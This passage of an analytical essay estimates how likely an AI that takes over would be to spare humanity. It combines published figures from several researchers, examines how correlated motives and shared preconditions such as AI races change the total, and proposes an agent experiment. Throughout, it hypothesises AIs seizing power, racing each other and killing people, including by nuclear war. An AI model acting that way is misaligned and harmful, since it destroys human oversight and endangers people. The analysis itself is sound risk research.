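Independence between the causes of death therefore hardly matters here, because each chance is small. It could matter more for the motives, but Greenblatt puts kindness, trade and simulations together into the 85 per cent, rather than listing separate chances in the notes and combining them. He then takes off 20 per cent for circumstances that would defeat any small motive: the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to acting. Those circumstances are common causes of failure, like the flood that disables every generator at once.

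If this probability were 50 per cent, the product would be 0.85 × 0.5, or about 43 per cent, and no number of extra small motives could raise the product above 50 per cent. If large motives cut the chance of failure by a quarter, as in Greenblatt's own figures, the product would rise to 53 per cent. Even then, the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity would increase from 25 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

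The 85 per cent contains a dependence of its own. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt later gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs care enough in themselves to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave 75 per cent to trade providing a reason to spend that much, on two conditions: the AIs care about acausal trade, and nobody pays them more for some other outcome. If both conditions hold and the two motives are independent, the chance of at least one is:

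1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 0.84

This is almost exactly his original figure. But a reader suggested that both numbers depended on how natural kindness is, and Greenblatt agreed that there was "an underlying correlation". If he came to think that humans, after reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both trade and the AIs themselves. If every AI that cared also had a reason to trade, the total would be 75 per cent.

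The two conditions on trade matter more than the correlation between the motives. If, for illustration, both conditions hold 60 per cent of the time, trade provides a motive in 45 per cent of cases. The total is then 64 per cent if the motives are independent and 45 per cent if they overlap completely. The 20 per cent deduction lowers these totals to 51 and 36 per cent.

Greenblatt's estimates have also changed considerably. In the 2023 discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, and later lowered this to 20 per cent. After the 2025 notes he became less optimistic again, giving a 35 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity and a 25 per cent chance of something effectively like extinction. Replacing the 15 per cent in the table with this 25 per cent brings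 the total chance of extinction to about 32 per cent. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what to count as extinction.

### Putting the other estimates on one footing

A reader of the Redwood Research notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but couldn't go above 10 to 15 per cent for the chance that AIs would care about people even a little. This reader gave 1 per cent to a preference left over from training and 1 per cent to trade with humans in other branches of the universe. The reader gave a joint 5 to 10 per cent to acausal trade with aliens and to keeping people to sell to aliens later, "since they're pretty correlated". Both require aliens who would be sad if humans were gone, even if a trillion other happy beings existed.

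Giving one figure for the pair avoids counting the kind aliens twice. The remaining assumptions about independence make little difference. If the three figures are independent, the total is 7 to 12 per cent, and if the two small ones add nothing, it is 5 to 10. The disagreement between this reader and Greenblatt therefore comes from their inputs, above all the one for training, and not from how they combine reasons. The reader thinks that if developers made an AI care about actual people, it probably wouldn't take over, and that a botched attempt would usually produce an AI that runs crude simulations of humans constantly praising it.

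In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thought a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths. Elsewhere he puts the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 per cent, which also implies that a takeover would have a 50 per cent chance of killing most humans. His estimate depends very little on whether the AIs' motives for sparing humanity are independent, because additional small motives would do little to prevent the war between AIs that he fears most.

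Levin's figures need converting before anyone compares them with these. He gives 29 per cent to extinction or a tiny captive remnant, 8 per cent to the death of between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to the death of fewer than 1 per cent. These cover every future, including those without a takeover. Given takeover, he expects 89 per cent of people to die. That fits if takeovers are exactly the 37 per cent of futures in which more than 1 per cent of people die, and if the middle group loses half its people on average:

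(29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 37 = 0.89

On this reading, 78 per cent of takeovers end in extinction or a tiny captive remnant, and none leaves nearly everyone alive. The expected death toll depends heavily on the second claim. If nearly bloodless takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the toll would drop from 89 to 70 per cent.

If AI disempowers humanity, MacAskill thinks the species has a more than 50 per cent chance, and perhaps 80 per cent or more, of surviving beyond 2100. But he expects people to feel fairly content in most such futures, so he seems to have milder events in mind than a violent seizure of power. *quick polls on agi doom* reports its author's estimates of 15 per cent for mass death and 60 per cent for bloodless disempowerment, given that people build AI as capable as themselves. If all the mass death comes from takeovers, these estimates imply that a fifth of takeovers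 cause it. The median estimate among the twelve people who answered the poll's question about mass death was also 15 per cent.

Some other figures give the overall chance of extinction rather than the chance of extinction if AI takes over. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. If takeover were the only cause, and led to extinction 25 per cent of the time, as Greenblatt estimates, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would require a 40 per cent chance of takeover in that decade. With Levin's estimate of 78 per cent, it would require a chance of about 13 per cent.

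Turchin gives his message about a 1 per cent chance of turning an unsafe AI into a safer one. If his forty or so arguments were independent and equally good, each would have about a 0.025 per cent chance of working. That is hard to reconcile with his belief that the chance of being in a simulation is probably above a half. He says the message won't work on a process with no goals, such as an economy that runs itself, or on an AI that is stupid, is tightly controlled in its thinking by its makers, ignores far-fetched possibilities, or wrongly believes it is already benevolent. Any one of these conditions would defeat most of the arguments at once, which suggests a better explanation for the low total. If only 1 per cent of unsafe AIs would listen to such a message, and each argument had an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading one of those, the total would again be about 1 per cent.

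| Source | What the figure covers | Nearest figure given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Takeover | 25% extinction, 50% expected deaths |
| Reader of the notes | Whether AIs that take over care about people | At least 85% chance of no motive to spare them |
| Christiano | Takeover, and deaths from it | 50% chance that most people die |
| Levin | All futures | 78% extinction or a tiny captive remnant, 89% expected deaths |
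| MacAskill | Disempowerment, up to 2100 | 20 to 50% extinction, or less |
| *quick polls on agi doom*, author | All futures with human-level AI | 20% chance of mass death |
| Axios, on Hubinger | All futures in the next decade | None without a chance of takeover |
| Turchin | Whether his message works | None |

The estimates in this table aren't independent. Greenblatt took part in the 2023 argument alongside Christiano, and MacAskill calls Greenblatt's notes probably the best thing written on expected deaths. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. Christiano asks readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and says he might give 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. Another researcher, whose figures came out close to Christiano's, guessed that the similarity mainly showed how uninformative such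 numbers are.

One way to avoid combining separate reasons for survival is to look at what happened to other species. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated what share of species die out when a much more capable one arises. The evidence includes large animals that vanished soon after humans reached them, projected extinctions of mammals, and island birds that met invasive mammals. The estimates range from 0 to 67 per cent, with a weighted average of 6.69 per cent. These rates already reflect any correlations between the reasons, because each surviving species survived through whatever mixture of luck, usefulness and mercy applied to it. But the average is probably too low for an AI that has already won, because humans have always needed a living planet and an AI might not.

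### What the reasons have in common

The reasons to spare people share five main preconditions. The AI must act on very small considerations, reason coherently, not be in a race with other AIs, find no better substitute for people, and be able to take power without killing most of them. Each column below shows what happens to the reasons if one precondition fails. "Yes" means the failure removes the reason, and "partly" means the failure weakens the reason or removes it only in some cases.

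| Reason to spare people | AI ignores tiny considerations | AI reasons incoherently | AIs race one another | AI finds a better substitute | AI takes power by mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight kindness | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Slight wish to do what is right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Possible future use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information and variety | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
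| Respect for property | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Fear of being in a simulation | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Payment from aliens or other branches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Some of these entries are debatable. An erratic AI might still act on a kind impulse, but it is unlikely to work out what simulators want. Respect for property depends on there being several AIs, so rivalry between them helps it until they go to war. Most entries for mass killing are "partly" because the AI could still spare the survivors, who could form a lasting population if there were enough of them.

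The arguments that an AI might be slightly kind and that it might fear being in a simulation overlap less than most pairs, since either motive may lead an AI to spare people without the other. The arguments that people might be useful later and that an AI might like variety fail in nearly the same circumstances, so having both adds little to the case that AI will spare humanity.

The preconditions are linked too. If several AIs are racing, each has a reason to seize power before a rival does, which makes risky or bloody plans more attractive. One reader of the Redwood Research notes feared that an AI with just enough working robots and factories would start a nuclear war, since the weapons are already in place and hurt people more than machines. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill well under half of humanity, perhaps less than a quarter. But he agreed that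 with more rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would gain from mass death. A race can therefore both remove most of the small motives to spare people and make killing during the takeover more likely.

### One total under three assumptions

Suppose, for illustration, that slight kindness would save humanity in 30 per cent of takeovers, fear of unseen observers in 20 per cent, and respect for property and humans' possible usefulness in 5 per cent each. Suppose also a separate 20 per cent chance of a war between AIs that kills everyone whatever the AIs' motives.

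| How the four reasons are related | At least one works | After allowing for war |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 40% |
| All need one precondition that has a 50% chance of holding | 40% | 32% |
| The others work only where kindness does | 30% | 24% |

In the middle row, the four reasons have independent chances of 60, 40, 10 and 10 per cent of working if the precondition holds. The chance that at least one works is then about 81 per cent. The precondition has a 50 per cent chance of holding, so the overall chance is about 40 per cent.

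Dependence lowers the total less here than it did with ten routes at 5 per cent each, where the total could fall from 40 per cent to 5. In this example kindness alone has a 30 per cent chance, and the total can't be lower than that, however the reasons are correlated. So anyone who thinks kindness fairly likely needn't worry much about how the other reasons combine, but if someone thinks every reason is weak, their estimate depends almost entirely on how they combine.

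Adding four more reasons at 5 per cent each raises the first column from 49 to 59 per cent if all eight are independent, and from 40 to 44 per cent if they share the precondition. The column does not change if they work only where kindness does.

### The precondition that matters most

The most important of the five possible failures is probably that very small considerations may not affect what an AI does. That possibility arises in every takeover, including those by a single AI, and the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources relies on small considerations having an effect. Christiano's ranking of the dangers would put the race between AIs first. A race may well be the worst of the five when it happens, but it requires several AIs of similar strength that can't reach an agreement.

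It is also quite uncertain whether a small motive to spare humanity would be enough. Greenblatt treats small motives as enough unless something gets in the way. One of his readers thought this was backwards, and that small motives do nothing unless an AI has some special feature that makes them count. The reader imagined a model that replaces galaxies with other things and picks each option with a probability that depends on how much it cares about that option. Given a single choice, the model might pick a preserved Earth 1 time in 100. If preserving the Earth took five steps and the model chose afresh at each one, it would complete all five only 1 time in 10 billion. If it stuck to its first choice, the chance would stay at 1 in 100. Independence therefore raises the chance that humanity is spared when any one of several motives is enough, but lowers it when a single motive has to win every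 time.

Another reader calculated that, if a person needs a hundred times their own weight in supplies and shelter, an AI could use the same matter to do as much computing in one second as all the world's present computers could do in about 3 billion years. Only an AI that measures the loss in absolute terms, rather than as a share of its wealth, would consider that too much computing to give up for one second of a person's life.

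A third reader noticed that how much AIs care about people on average doesn't determine the probability that a given AI cares enough to spare them. Sparing people takes so little that AIs might easily care enough on average. But an average of ten times the necessary amount could mean that every AI cares ten times as much as it needs to, or that 1 in 100 cares a thousand times as much as it needs to and the rest don't care at all.

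Researchers could test whether present models treat a small concern as a share of their wealth. They could give AI agents long tasks with budgets of a thousand, a million and a billion dollars, in which the agent could prevent some harm to bystanders by spending a millionth of its budget. Nobody would remind the agent about the bystanders, and preventing the harm would take several decisions. If agents kept paying the millionth as the budgets grew, they would be treating the concern as a share of their wealth. If they paid a tenth of a cent but refused to pay a thousand dollars, or agreed at the start and forgot by the fifth decision, small motives would look much less reliable. A model's behaviour with an imaginary budget is only modest evidence about an AI that controls the world.

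Even modest evidence about a shared precondition would change the total more than adding reasons to the list would. Suppose the shared precondition in the middle row is that the AI acts on tiny considerations. Suppose also that agents are three times as likely to keep paying if powerful AIs would do so too. Seeing the agents keep paying would then raise the probability of the precondition from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance that at least one reason works from 40 to 60 per cent. If the agents stopped, and stopping were three times as likely if powerful AIs would not keep paying, that chance would fall to 20 per cent.
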